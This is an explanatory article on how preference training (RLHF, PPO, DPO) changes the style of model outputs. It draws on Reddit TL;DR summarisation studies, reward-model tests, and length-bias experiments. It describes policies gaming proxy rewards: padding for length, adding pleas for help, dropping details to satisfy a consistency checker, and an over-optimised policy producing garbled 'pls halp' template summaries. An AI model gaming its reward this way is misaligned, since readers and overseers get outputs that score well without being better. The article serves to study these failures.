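# How training on human preferences changes the style of summaries and other model outputs

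## How are language models trained on human preferences, and what is a stylistic side effect?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model towards outputs that people prefer. People compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one, a second network learns to predict their picks, and the language model is then trained to produce outputs that the second network scores highly. Developers turned to this method because nobody can write down a rule for much of what makes a text good. For example, no simple formula detects when an accurate summary misses the point of its source, but most readers would notice if they saw a better summary next to it.

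Developers start with a model that has only learned to continue text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, an executive order and other web page fragments. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped. Developers call all training after the first phase post-training. It usually includes practice on example answers, tuning on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Lambert describes the preference stage as largely a matter of style. By 2026 that stage is one of many, so it is easier to understand through an older and simpler case, the summarising of Reddit posts.

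### The TL;DR dataset

Reddit users who write a long post often add a short summary labeled "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI started from an existing collection of about 3 million posts with such summaries. They removed duplicates, very long posts and forums that outsiders would struggle to follow, and kept only posts whose summary was 24 to 48 tokens long. (A token is a word or a piece of one, the unit in which a model reads and writes.) That left 123,169 posts, of which they held back about 5% for testing. About two thirds of the posts are about relationships, including the 54% that come from a single forum, r/relationships.

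The team did not use the more common dataset of news articles because a summariser can do very well there by copying the opening sentences. They set the length window to limit the effect of length on judgements of quality, though a window of 24 to 48 tokens still lets one summary be twice as long as another. The window also applied only to the summaries written by Reddit authors. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the whole procedure with open models and found that raters had compared summaries of up to 169 tokens, while the longest summary by a Reddit author had 53 by the same count.

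### From comparisons to a reward model

Training begins with a supervised baseline, a pretrained model further trained to predict the summaries that people wrote of their own posts. Stiennon and colleagues point out that this training objective does not distinguish between inventing a fact and picking the wrong synonym, and that it rewards the model for reproducing poor summaries as well as good ones.

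The next step is therefore to collect judgements. OpenAI used about 80 raters, all paid contractors, according to its plain-language account of the project. A rater saw a Reddit post with two summaries and chose the better one. The summaries came from the supervised baseline, later tuned models and the people who wrote the posts. The team released 64,832 of these comparisons. Preference data consists of such records, each with a prompt, a preferred output and a rejected one. In later systems the rater is often another language model.

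Raters do not always agree on which summary is better. Stiennon and colleagues give the example of a post by a bride who dreads shopping for a dress without her mother. Four raters chose a summary that covered more of her troubles but got one of them wrong, and three chose a summary that was accurate but left out most of the post. A network that predicts choices like these therefore has to estimate the probability that a rater will prefer one summary over another.

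This network is the reward model. In the 2020 project it was a copy of the supervised baseline with one extra layer, which turns the network's reading of a post and a summary into a single number, the score. For each comparison, training reduces the following loss:

loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) )

Here x is the post, r(x, y) is the score of summary y, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula is based on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the gap between two scores determines the probability that a judge prefers one item to the other. With equal scores, each summary has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring summary's chance rises to about 62% with a gap of 0.5, 73% with a gap of 1, and 88% with a gap of 2. The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred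 summary one point higher, and 1.31 if it scores the rejected summary one point higher, in which case training shifts the scores more strongly.

Lambert notes that adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predicted probabilities, so a score of 3 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. To give the scores a reference point, Stiennon and colleagues shifted them so that the Reddit authors' summaries averaged 0.

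Style affects the reward mainly because the reward model can lower its loss by using any feature that helps distinguish preferred texts from rejected ones. The loss has no separate term for accuracy, coverage or clarity. If the preferred summaries in a dataset end with a question more often than the rejected ones, the reward model can predict the raters' choices slightly better by scoring questions higher. It will do so even if every rater was paying attention to something else.

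### Tuning the policy

The policy is the language model that the developers are tuning. It starts as a copy of the supervised baseline. It writes a summary of a post, the reward model scores the summary, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring summaries become more probable. The main runs of the 2020 project went through this cycle a million times. The quantity that PPO raises is the score minus a charge:

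R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_baseline(y|x) )

In this objective, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes summary y for post x, and π_baseline(y|x) is the probability that the supervised baseline writes it. If tuning makes a summary 100 times as probable, the logarithm is 4.6. With β at 0.05, the value that Stiennon and colleagues used, the objective subtracts 0.23 points from that summary's score. The average of the logarithm over everything the policy writes is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, so the deduction is called the KL penalty. The larger of the project's two final policies ended at a divergence of 14, so its penalty averaged about 0.7 points per summary.

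The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and keeps it close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where the scores are meaningful. OpenAI describes the reward model as "only a proxy" for what people prefer. If training moves the policy too far from the baseline in pursuit of a higher score, people start to like its summaries less even as the score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

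The penalty for a given change in probability is the same whether the change makes summaries more accurate or merely wordier. Training can therefore still favor a new stylistic habit that adds a little reward and needs only a small shift in probability, which is partly why slight preferences can turn into strong habits.

Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model without tuning anything. The baseline writes N outputs for the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The divergence from the baseline is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 3.2 for N = 64 and only 5.2 for N = 512. Stiennon and colleagues found that best-of-N and PPO gave summaries of similar quality at the same average reward, although the PPO policy had moved farther from the baseline to reach that reward. Best-of-N takes a lot of computation per answer, but it is useful for diagnosis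 because, as Lambert stresses, it does not alter the underlying model. If the outputs selected from sets of 64 are longer than the average sample, the reward model's ranking must be responsible.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on human preferences without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the exact solution to the objective above: the best policy multiplies the baseline's probability for each output by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Conversely, any policy implies a reward, β log( π(y|x) / π_baseline(y|x) ), plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when two outputs for the same prompt are compared. Rafailov and colleagues substituted this implied reward for r in the reward-model loss and trained the policy directly on the pairs, much as one would train a classifier.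 Each step makes the preferred text more probable relative to the rejected one, with the most weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. DPO takes much less compute because it needs no fresh samples during training, and Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models that used it. Since DPO learns from the same pairs, the policy can still pick up any stylistic leanings in them.

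### Style, voice and side effects

Style is the length, layout, wording and tone of a text, as distinct from its content. Lambert uses the word more narrowly, for tone and manner, and calls lists, line breaks and emojis "format". Lambert compares two answers to the question of what RLHF is, from versions of the same Tülu 3 model before and after preference tuning. The first is four paragraphs of prose. The second is longer and has numbered lists with bold labels, followed by sections on applications and challenges. Lambert judges the two to contain similar information, so most of what changed is style.

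Voice is the part of style that covers who seems to be speaking and how. The summaries "My boyfriend forgot my birthday" and "A woman's boyfriend forgot her birthday" report the same event, but the first is written as if by the post's author and the second is written about her. Voice also includes whether the speaker sounds pleading, confident or friendly.

A stylistic side effect is a change of style that preference training causes and that its designers did not aim for. To establish one, a researcher has to show that preference training caused the change, usually by comparing the model with the supervised baseline, and has to know what the designers wanted. A warmer tone would be a side effect in a tool for summarising contracts, but not in an assistant whose developers selected for warmth. Designers' wishes are also rarely complete. The instructions that Stiennon and colleagues gave their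 raters listed style last among six criteria, gave it the least weight, and asked only that a summary be in the same style as the post. That arguably covers whether to write in the first person. The only guidance on length was a separate request that the summary be "short and to-the-point".

Length is where the trouble with the definition shows most clearly. Take an invented post by a woman who lent her brother $800 for car repairs. He promised to repay her by March, it is now June, and he has just bought a games console. Their mother thinks she should drop the matter. She asks Reddit whether to raise it at a family dinner. Here are two possible summaries:

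> A: Lent my brother $800 for car repairs and he hasn't paid me back. Should I bring it up at dinner?
>
> B: Lent my brother $800 for car repairs. He promised to pay me back by March, it's now June, and he just bought a games console. Mum says to let it go. Should I bring it up at dinner?

Most raters would probably choose B, and they could justify it, because A omits the broken promise and the console, which change how a stranger would answer the question. But B is also nearly twice as long, at 38 words against 20, and a hurried rater might choose it only because the extra length makes it look more careful. The preference data would be the same in either case. A third summary, padded to 38 words with no new facts, would separate the two explanations. The 2020 dataset did not systematically include such summaries, because its pairs were whatever the models and the Reddit authors had produced.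 A reward model trained on many pairs like A and B can therefore learn to favour coverage, length, or a blend of the two, and fit the raters' choices about equally well.

Length control, a statistical adjustment that estimates which output would win if both were equally long, doesn't help much either. It removes the benefit of padding, but it also removes some of the credit B deserves, because the date, the console and the mother's advice all take words to include. How much credit B deserves for these details depends on what the summary is for. Stiennon and colleagues concede that judging quality on this task involves "an arbitrary decision about how to trade off summary length vs. coverage". Their raters tended to favour the longer summary, and the tuned models came to write longer ones.

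## How did the first summarisers trained on human feedback change in style and voice?

In their 2020 Reddit project, Stiennon and colleagues tuned policies with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns), against 405 billion in the Llama model quoted earlier, and these policies only summarised. But the team published enough material to follow a change of style from the reward model to the finished text. Besides ratings and random samples, they released the output of a policy they had deliberately over-optimised, and tests in which they altered a summary and recorded how its score changed.

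### Length, coverage and copying

The most obvious change was that summaries became longer. *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's plain-language account, reports that the Reddit summaries grew to the maximum length the system allowed. The team also tested the models on news articles, which neither model had been trained to summarise. The 6.7B baseline's news summaries averaged 127 characters, while the 6.7B tuned policy's averaged 175, an increase of 38%.

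Much of the extra length came from added information. Raters scored summaries from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality, and the tuned models gained most on coverage, which measures how much of the post's important content a summary includes. In one of the random samples, an 18-year-old has been out with a classmate several times and can't tell whether they are a couple. The baseline's 17-word summary hardly differs from the post's title, and it scored 2 for coverage. The tuned policy's 42-word summary scored 7. It mentions three dates, the poster's suspicion that the girl does not see this as a relationship, and the question of whether to ask her. When the team compared summaries at equal length, the tuned policy kept most of its advantage.

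Tuning reduced copying in the larger model but increased it in the smaller one. The team had reason to watch for copying, since OpenAI's summarisers of the year before had mostly learned to copy. They found the longest sequence of two-word pairs that a summary shares, in the same order, with its post, and divided its length by the number of pairs in the summary. A summary lifted whole from the post would score 100%. The overlap fell from 48.9% to 46.0% in the 6.7B model and rose from 49.0% to 53.3% in the 1.3B model. In a 36-word summary, which has 35 pairs, that is about one copied pair fewer for the larger model and one or two more for the smaller.

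The same split appears on news articles, where overlap fell from 56.9% to 51.2% in the larger model and rose from 59.5% to 64.8% in the smaller. The news figures are not independent confirmation, because they come from the same two policies. With only one policy of each size, it is hard to tell whether size or luck in training determined the direction of the change. Supervised training had a much bigger effect than human feedback did in either model. Models with no training on summaries, which the team prompted with examples instead, had overlaps of 61% to 76% on Reddit posts.

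The larger 6.7B policy came to copy less, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the raters' choices. When two summaries came from the same 6.7B baseline, raters picked the one with more copying 56.4% of the time, and the 6.7B reward model scored it higher 58.0% of the time. Perhaps the summaries with more copying were also more accurate, and the policy found ways to be accurate while copying less.

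In the same kind of comparison for length, raters picked the longer summary 56.9% of the time and the reward model scored it higher 60.3% of the time. The policy's summaries grew to the length limit. Two preferences of nearly the same size in the reward model therefore came with opposite changes in the policy. To learn how tuning changes style, researchers need to examine the tuned outputs as well as the preferences.

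### Speaking as the poster

The paper's main example of a tuned summary concerns someone about to go on a first date at the beach. The 6.7B tuned policy wrote the summary in the first person, as if it were the poster, asked for tips and ended with thanks. The result reads more like a short post than a description of one. This example alone doesn't show that human feedback taught the model to write as the poster and ask for help.

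The random samples in the appendix support only part of that conclusion. They include three Reddit posts, and on all three the supervised baseline also wrote in the poster's voice and ended with a question mark. Here is how the 6.7B summaries end, before and after tuning:

| Subject of the post | Baseline's ending | Tuned policy's ending | Words in the whole summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgot to give a boss her schedule | "What do I do?" | "What can I do to redeem myself?" | 27, then 33 |
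| Can't tell whether a girl is his girlfriend | "I don't know how to read this relationship?" | "is that implied by asking her out multiple times?" | 17, then 42 |
| Boyfriend neglects everything for a video game | "What can I do?" | "What can I do to get him to stop?" | 18, then 27 |

The first-person voice came before any human feedback. Reddit users write their TL;DRs as themselves, so a model that imitates them does the same. Even the 6.7B model without summary training, prompted with examples, wrote "I royally screwed up and I don't know what to do" for the first post. In these samples, tuning made the request for advice more specific. None of the summaries from tuned models of either size includes any thanks, so that part of the beach example may be unusual. The sample is small, with only three posts, all from r/relationships and all asking for advice.

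Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure with a different family of models and provide more samples, which show a clearer shift. They printed summaries of the same four posts from models of several sizes. Three of the posts ask for advice: a man has feelings for a friend, another man's girlfriend has kissed two people at a party, and a new mother gets sore knees when she runs. For these three posts, the 1B and 2.8B models give six pairs of summaries from before and after PPO. All six tuned summaries include a question to the reader, but only two of the six baseline summaries do. The other four state the poster's uncertainty without a question. For the man with feelings for a friend, the 1B baseline ended with "I'm not sure how to get them out of my head", and the tuned model with "What do I do? Completely lost". The tuned 2.8B model produced a question about whether anyone had "been in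 a similar situation", a stock phrase of advice forums that does not appear in the man's post.

The openings also changed. All three sizes of tuned model began that man's summary with "Been with", followed by his girlfriend and the five years they had been together, while the baselines began with a full sentence about his feelings. Two of the tuned summaries in the 2020 samples also start with "Been". This may be because dropping the subject leaves room for another fact when a policy is already writing up to a length limit, but neither team tested this explanation. Huang and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models with the original pretrained model word by word. Most of the words in the tuned summaries were the ones the pretrained model would have ranked first at that point. The differences were mainly at the start and at the end, where the tuned models stopped and the pretrained model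 would have continued.

The fourth post comes from r/pettyrevenge, where people tell stories about getting even. The poster was woken by a parent's loud television and retaliated by playing "Gangnam Style" on repeat. None of the three tuned summaries includes a request for advice. One ends with "Very satisfying aftermath" and another with "Got some sweet revenge", as a poster in that forum might.

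The poster's voice disappears in summaries of news articles. The 2020 paper's random samples include a story about a Dutch company that hired pole-dancing robots and one about a family removed from a flight because of a crying toddler. The tuned policies summarised both in the third person, as a newspaper would, and made no request to the reader. At ordinary strength, tuning seems to have strengthened whatever voice suits the source rather than producing a single voice for every text.

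### The over-optimised policy

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could trust a reward model by training a series of policies against an earlier 1.3B version, using different KL coefficients. Huang and colleagues list the labels in the released data, which give the policies' divergences from the baseline as 2, 6, 9, 22, 69 and 260. In the validation data, raters compared each policy's summaries with the Reddit authors' own between 740 and 1,084 times.

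Light tuning against the reward model improved the summaries, but further tuning led to over-optimisation, and eventually the summaries got worse as their predicted reward rose. OpenAI reports that the best samples had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the Reddit authors' summaries, so samples tuned past that point scored higher than nearly everything people had written for the task.

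A divergence of 260 is very large for such short texts. Over a 48-token summary, it averages 5.4 per token, which means the policy made its typical token over 200 times as probable as the baseline did. The final 6.7B policy's divergence of 14 corresponds to a factor of about 1.3.

OpenAI shows summaries of one post at three strengths of tuning. In the post, a 28-year-old man who surfs and snowboards asks whether it is too late to take up gymnastics, and mentions at the end that he lives in San Jose. With no tuning, the summary begins "I want to do gymnastics, but I'm 28 yrs old." At a divergence of 9, it begins "28yo guy would like to get into gymnastics", then slips back into the first person to ask whether it is too late "for me given I live in San Jose CA". This version adds where he lives but wrongly gives that as the reason it might be too late, when he is worried about his age. At 260,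 the summary describes a "28yo dude" who "stubbornly postponees" his hobby, and ends with "pls".

The appendix sets eight of the over-optimised summaries beside the ones that the Reddit authors wrote. Parts of three pairs are enough to show the pattern:

| Reddit author | Over-optimised policy |
|---|---|
| "I would like to learn how to do gymnastics" | "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" |
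| "the landlord hasn't repaired it after numerous discussions" | "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" |
| "Laid off almost a year ago, up to my ears in debt" | "kid stubbornly postponees pursuing job citing medical reasons" |

The summaries refer to the people in the posts as types, such as a dude, a landlord, a kid or an employee. When the poster is the subject, the summary describes him in the third person, although it sometimes slips into the first person with "mine" or a plea for help at the end. All eight summaries follow almost the same template. Someone does something, usually "stubbornly", despite a reason not to, and three question marks follow. Then comes "negatively effecting", a list of the areas of life that suffer, and some form of the invented word "thoghtwise". The summary calls somebody's policy, attitude or behaviour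 "dumbass", usually demands that it change, and ends with "pls", accompanied by "halp" in five of the eight.

Stiennon and colleagues say the summaries still reflect "the rough gist of the post", and a reader could match most of them to the right post. But the template also adds claims that the posts don't support. The summary of a man's question about gymnastics says he is putting it off for logistical reasons, which is wrong, and adds an academic harm that his post never mentions. Another poster, who had been laid off, wrote about looking for motivation to find work, and the policy described the poster as a kid with a "selfish/lazy attitude". The template includes someone to blame, so the change in style also changed the content.

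The template probably grew out of features that improve a summary in moderation. A good summary of a relationship post covers who is involved, what the other person keeps doing, what the poster has tried, how much it hurts and what the poster wants to know. The over-optimised summaries have a slot for nearly all of these. The team did not test this account, and it doesn't explain "thoghtwise", which may just be a string that happened to score well among outputs for which the reward model had no human judgements to learn from.

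Over-optimisation can also produce styles that don't follow this template. Two of the 1B runs by Huang and colleagues drifted to KL divergences of about 50 and 85, and their rewards were higher than those of other runs even after the KL penalty. GPT-3.5, the judge in that project, preferred their summaries to the Reddit authors' less than 20% of the time. These policies had begun to run words together. One sample complains in the first person about a best friend on social media and ends "Opinionsandadvicewouldbegreatlyappreciated". It is completely different from the "28yo dude" summary in spelling, layout and point of view, but it also appeals for help.

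### What the reward models scored highly

An over-optimised policy shows where a reward model fails, but its summaries change in many features at once. The team therefore also tested the reward models directly, on pairs of summaries that differed in a known way.

To test how the reward models scored appeals for help, the team added "What should I do?" to the end of summaries written by posters on r/tifu, a forum where people share embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice. The 1.3B reward model scored the version with the question higher 65.7% of the time, while the 6.7B model did so 25.5% of the time. The larger model had therefore largely learned that the question does not belong there. The policy that produced the "pls halp" summaries was trained against a 1.3B reward model that predated the team's final version.

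For a test of length, the team asked people to improve existing summaries, then had other people and the reward models compare the versions without telling the raters which was the edited one. The results depended on whether the edit had made the summary longer or shorter:

| Type of edit | People preferred the edit | 6.7B reward model scored it higher | 1.3B reward model scored it higher |
|---|---|---|---|
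| Made the summary longer | 88.6% | 89.2% | 86.8% |
| Made the summary shorter | 76.2% | 66.0% | 63.6% |

These figures come from the appendix. The main text gives 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people on the shorter edits, a slightly wider gap. In the appendix figures, the 6.7B reward model matched people when an improvement added words and fell ten points behind when it removed them, which suggests that the model favoured length more than people did. The overall averages in the same table also imply that about three quarters of people's edits to improve a summary made it longer.

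A related comparison used sentences copied from the post. The 6.7B reward model scored the post's first two sentences higher than a summary by the post's author 26.2% of the time, and the first three sentences higher 43.6% of the time. Not all of this rise is a mistake, because a third sentence usually adds some information, but a Reddit post often opens with just a greeting and some background. In the random samples, raters gave two-sentence openings overall scores of 1, 2 and 3 out of 7.

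The larger reward model was sometimes less reliable than the smaller one. When the team compared a post's title written twice with the title alone, the 1.3B model scored the repeated title higher 15.4% of the time and the 6.7B model did so 41.6% of the time. Repeating the title adds only length, so preferring it is a clearer error than preferring the three-sentence openings. The larger model's improvement on unwanted questions therefore can't be explained by its being better at everything.

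Both reward models did respond to meaning. When the team swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that it credited actions to the wrong person, the 6.7B model scored the original higher 97.4% of the time and the 1.3B model 93.1%. Small corrections could also change the score considerably. One summary wrongly said that the author no longer liked a girl. Correcting it to say that he "still" liked her raised the score by 0.64, which increases the predicted chance of winning a comparison from 50% to about 65%. But another correction, from losing a good "friend" to losing a good "phone", lowered the score by the same amount. Although the reward models favoured lengthening and pleading, they could often score a better summary higher, which is partly why modest tuning against them worked so well.

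### Where the request for advice came from

The advice-seeking ending most likely comes from the mix of posts. This is an inference, because the team didn't train a reward model on a different mix to compare. The training set drew 54% of its posts from r/relationships, 7.5% from r/relationship_advice and 2.4% from r/dating_advice, with smaller shares from forums for legal, financial and general advice. Stories from r/tifu made up 6.6%, and r/pettyrevenge 0.5%. For most posts in this mix, a summary that ends with the poster's question is better than one that leaves it out. A reward model that scores summaries higher for a closing question on every post will therefore be right most of the time, and the story forums supply few examples to correct it.

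The raters' instructions also encouraged this, since they called for summaries that serve the same purpose as the post. A question at the end of an advice post's summary is therefore hard to call a side effect, because the designers had asked for something like it. The same ending is an error when the post is an embarrassing story, and the reward models' scores reflected this to different degrees. It is less clear how often the tuned policies made that error. They never made it in the r/pettyrevenge samples from Huang and colleagues, possibly because the supervised baseline seldom ends a story with a question and the KL penalty discourages departures from that baseline. The over-optimised policy was much less constrained. One of the eight Reddit posters had left a password saved on a work computer, and their replacement was now watching Netflix all day. The poster's own summary contains no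 request, but the policy's version ends with "pls halp".

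## Why do outputs grow longer under some rewards and shorter under others?

OpenAI's Reddit summarisers came to write longer summaries, but that project tested only one kind of reward, so we can't tell from its results whether reinforcement learning lengthens text in general or whether the growth came from what this reward model scored highly. Separating the two requires running the same procedure with different rewards. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues came closest to doing this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023).

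The Google team used PPO with a KL penalty on three tasks and built all its reward models from T5, a family of Google language models. For Reddit posts, it trained the reward models on OpenAI's comparisons. For one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles, it trained them to predict whether one text supports another, so a high score meant the summary was factually consistent with the article. For an assistant's replies in a conversation, it trained them on people's choices of the more helpful reply.

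| Task | What a high score predicts | What changed during tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | People prefer the summary | Length in characters doubled |
| News summaries | The article supports the summary | Length fell quickly, and so did the share of numbers |
| Assistant replies | People find the reply more helpful | Lists rose to about 50% of replies |

The Reddit and news policies started from the same pretrained model and were trained with the same algorithm, so neither the model nor the algorithm can explain why the Reddit summaries grew longer and the news summaries shorter. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Reddit posts and news articles call for different summaries and the assistant was a different model. The KL coefficient also varied, from 0.01 for Reddit to 0.03 for news and 0.05 for the assistant. The Reddit penalty was the weakest the team tried on that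 task, which left the summaries free to double in length. But a weak penalty only lets a policy move further from its baseline, so the reward must determine whether outputs get longer or shorter.

In the Reddit data, preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, so the growth in length continues an existing tendency. The lists are harder to explain. About 8% of the replies in the assistant's preference data were lists, and the share was roughly the same among preferred and rejected replies. Yet half of the tuned replies were lists. The reward models may have associated lists with something else that raters liked, such as covering several points, but the team didn't test this.

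### Why averaging reward models did not help

Eisenstein and colleagues tested a remedy for reward-model errors. They trained five reward models on the same data, starting from five networks whose pretraining differed only in the random seed, and tuned the policy to raise the average of the five scores. If one reward model mistakenly gives a bad summary a high score, the other four scores should lower the average.

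The method improved outputs overall. The Reddit summary with the highest average score out of 64 beat the baseline's summary 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% when a single reward model chose the summary. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, which may inflate both figures. But policies tuned on the average score showed the same changes in length, lists and numbers as policies tuned on a single reward model.

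Averaging cancels only the errors that the reward models don't share. Suppose doubling a summary's length raises the scores that five reward models give it by 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The average rises by 1.0. One of the more cautious rules the team tried subtracts the standard deviation of the scores to penalise disagreement, but here that would take off only about 0.14.

Given the same 16 summaries, two of the five reward models with different pretraining would pick different winners more than half the time. They agreed about length because they had all learned from the same comparisons, which included few summaries as long as the ones the policy eventually wrote. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that a group of models tends to disagree usefully about borderline cases like those in its training data. Far from that data, the models can all extend the same trend in the same wrong direction,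 and their agreement then looks like confidence.

### Why a reward for factual consistency shortens summaries

The news task came from an earlier Google project, *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023). Its reward was the logarithm of a classifier's estimated probability that the summary follows from the source text. The dataset, XSum, treats the first sentence of a BBC article as the summary and the rest as the source. The first sentence often contains facts that the rest of the article never repeats, and an earlier study had found that only about 20% of these summaries follow from their source. A model trained to imitate them therefore learns to add unsupported details.

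Tuning with the new reward raised the share of summaries the classifier accepted from 64% to 95% and cut the average summary length from 21.7 to 17.7 tokens. When the team gave more weight to staying near the baseline, the share rose to only 83% and the length fell to 20.1 tokens.

The team also looked at 60 cases where the classifier's label for a summary changed during training, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them the policy had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced one with something vaguer. For example, one summary's description of two astronauts changed from "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth". Another summary kept the arrest of two people but dropped "on suspicion of manslaughter".

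Dropping details raises the reward. If each detail in a summary has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, a summary with two details is fully correct 81% of the time, and one with four details 66% of the time. On a logarithmic scale, the rewards are about −0.21 and −0.42, so each further detail lowers the reward by about 0.11. Nothing in the reward offsets this loss, because the classifier checks only whether the statements in the summary are supported. A rater who compares two summaries does count a missing detail as a fault, so a reward model trained on those comparisons can favour including it.

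Shorter summaries were not worse in this case. Human raters answered yes-or-no questions about 100 articles' summaries, and the proportion of yes answers rose on each of these:

| Question | Supervised baseline | After tuning for consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Does the article support the summary? | 27.3% | 56.6% |
| Does it give the salient information? | 61.6% | 78.0% |
| Is it concise? | 35.0% | 61.0% |

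Many of the details lost by the 11-billion-parameter policies above were presumably ones that the article didn't support or that readers didn't need. With the same training, however, a 220-million-parameter policy learned to write summaries half as long as the BBC's own, which Roit and colleagues describe as "hacking" the reward. They suggest that the larger baseline constrains a policy more because it gives uninformative summaries a lower probability.

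Roit and colleagues also applied their reward to the Reddit posts, which removes the difference in source texts. Their supervised baseline averaged 27.7 tokens per summary and their tuned policy 26.6. OpenAI's 6.7B policy, tuned on human preferences, averaged 37.1 on the same test set. OpenAI's policy started from a different model, so the ten-token difference isn't due to the reward alone, but each reward moved length in the expected direction.

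### Did the longer Reddit summaries copy more?

Eisenstein and colleagues report that their Reddit summaries became more extractive as well as longer. Their evidence is that the longest common subsequence between post and summary doubled in length. This subsequence is the longest series of characters that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

However, the summaries had also doubled in length. If a 120-character summary has a 90-character common subsequence with its post, the subsequence is 75% as long as the summary. Doubling both lengths, to 240 and 180 characters, leaves the share at 75%. The measure also counts many matches that aren't copying. A Reddit post is much longer than its summary and uses the same common letters, so even a summary written entirely in new words will match many characters in order.

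A figure caption in the same paper contradicts this description, giving the measure as the longest common *substring*, which is an unbroken run of characters. If the team computed that, the evidence for more copying is stronger, because a policy that keeps copying five words at a time can double the length of its summaries without doubling its longest copied run.

Measures that account for length show no clear general increase in copying. In the OpenAI project, the share of overlapping word pairs rose after tuning in the 1.3B model and fell in the 6.7B model. Roit and colleagues analysed the 6.7B model's published summaries and found that 89.2% of the tokens also appeared in the post, compared with 91.4% for their own baseline summaries. The typical copied stretch was also slightly shorter in the 6.7B model's summaries. The underlying models again differ, but the OpenAI summaries were a third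 longer than the baseline summaries and no more extractive.

### How much of the reward gain comes from length?

Longer outputs may score higher because they are longer or because they are better. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried to measure these two effects separately. They tuned models with 7 billion parameters on three datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to general questions. Stack contains pairs of answers from Stack Exchange's technical forums, and the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. RLCD contains synthetic conversations in which a language model wrote the preferred and rejected replies under different instructions.

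The team sorted the answers from before and after tuning into buckets 20 tokens wide, so that an answer of 105 tokens was compared only with others of about the same length. The non-length reward gain is the average improvement within buckets:

non-length gain = Σ w_b × ( mean tuned score in b − mean baseline score in b )

Here b is a bucket and w_b is the share of answers in it. The rest of the total gain comes from moving answers into longer buckets, where scores are higher anyway.

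| Dataset | Average tokens, before and after | Total reward gain | Non-length gain | Share not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, then 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 203, then 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59, then 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

On WebGPT, a gain of 0.82 means that the reward model gives a typical tuned answer about a 69% chance of being preferred to a baseline answer. When the two answers are the same length, the gain is 0.02 and the chance is 50.5%.

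The 2% is a rough estimate because one set of answers averages 100 tokens and the other 230, so few buckets contain enough of both for a fair comparison. The team repeated the analysis with a KL coefficient three times as large, which kept WebGPT answers to 120 tokens. The non-length share was then 15%, but the total gain was only 0.20. Length accounts for most of the improvement in either case. Stack's 53% is also hard to interpret, because its baseline answers were already close to the maximum length and had little room to grow. Singhal and colleagues suggest that technical answers may also depend more on features other than length.

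The bucket method can't distinguish length from information either. In one WebGPT question, the model had to choose which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate. The baseline answered only paper cups and plastic cups, which is wrong. The tuned model correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then explained at length why a magnet would not separate the glass, the cups, or the sand and salt. The tuned model's answer is both better and longer, but if long answers usually score higher, the method attributes the difference to length.

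### Rewarding length and nothing else

Singhal and colleagues then discarded the learned reward model and rewarded length directly:

reward = 1 − | length / target − 1 |

The reward is 1 for an answer of exactly the target length and falls as the answer gets shorter or longer. The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The table below shows how often each method's answers beat the baseline's, with their average length in tokens in brackets.

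| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight baseline answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

A reward based only on an answer's length did about as well as a network trained on tens of thousands of judgements. This is consistent with preference training only making text longer, but the last two rows show that the judges didn't reward length alone. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight baseline answers gave more tokens than the length-only reward did, but almost no improvement.

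Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty explains the rest. The easiest way to lengthen an answer is to repeat text, but the baseline model is unlikely to produce repetitive text, so repetition incurs a large penalty. A model that has to write more while sounding like the baseline may have to add description. On this account, the length-only reward indirectly taught the model to write fuller answers, and removing the penalty allowed it to pad. The team did not test this hypothesis further.

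The win rates come from 12 simulated annotators rather than people. These annotators are OpenAI models prompted in different ways to choose between two answers. They may favour longer answers more than people do, in which case all four rows overstate the improvement. The comparison between rows is more reliable than any single figure because the same annotators judged them all.

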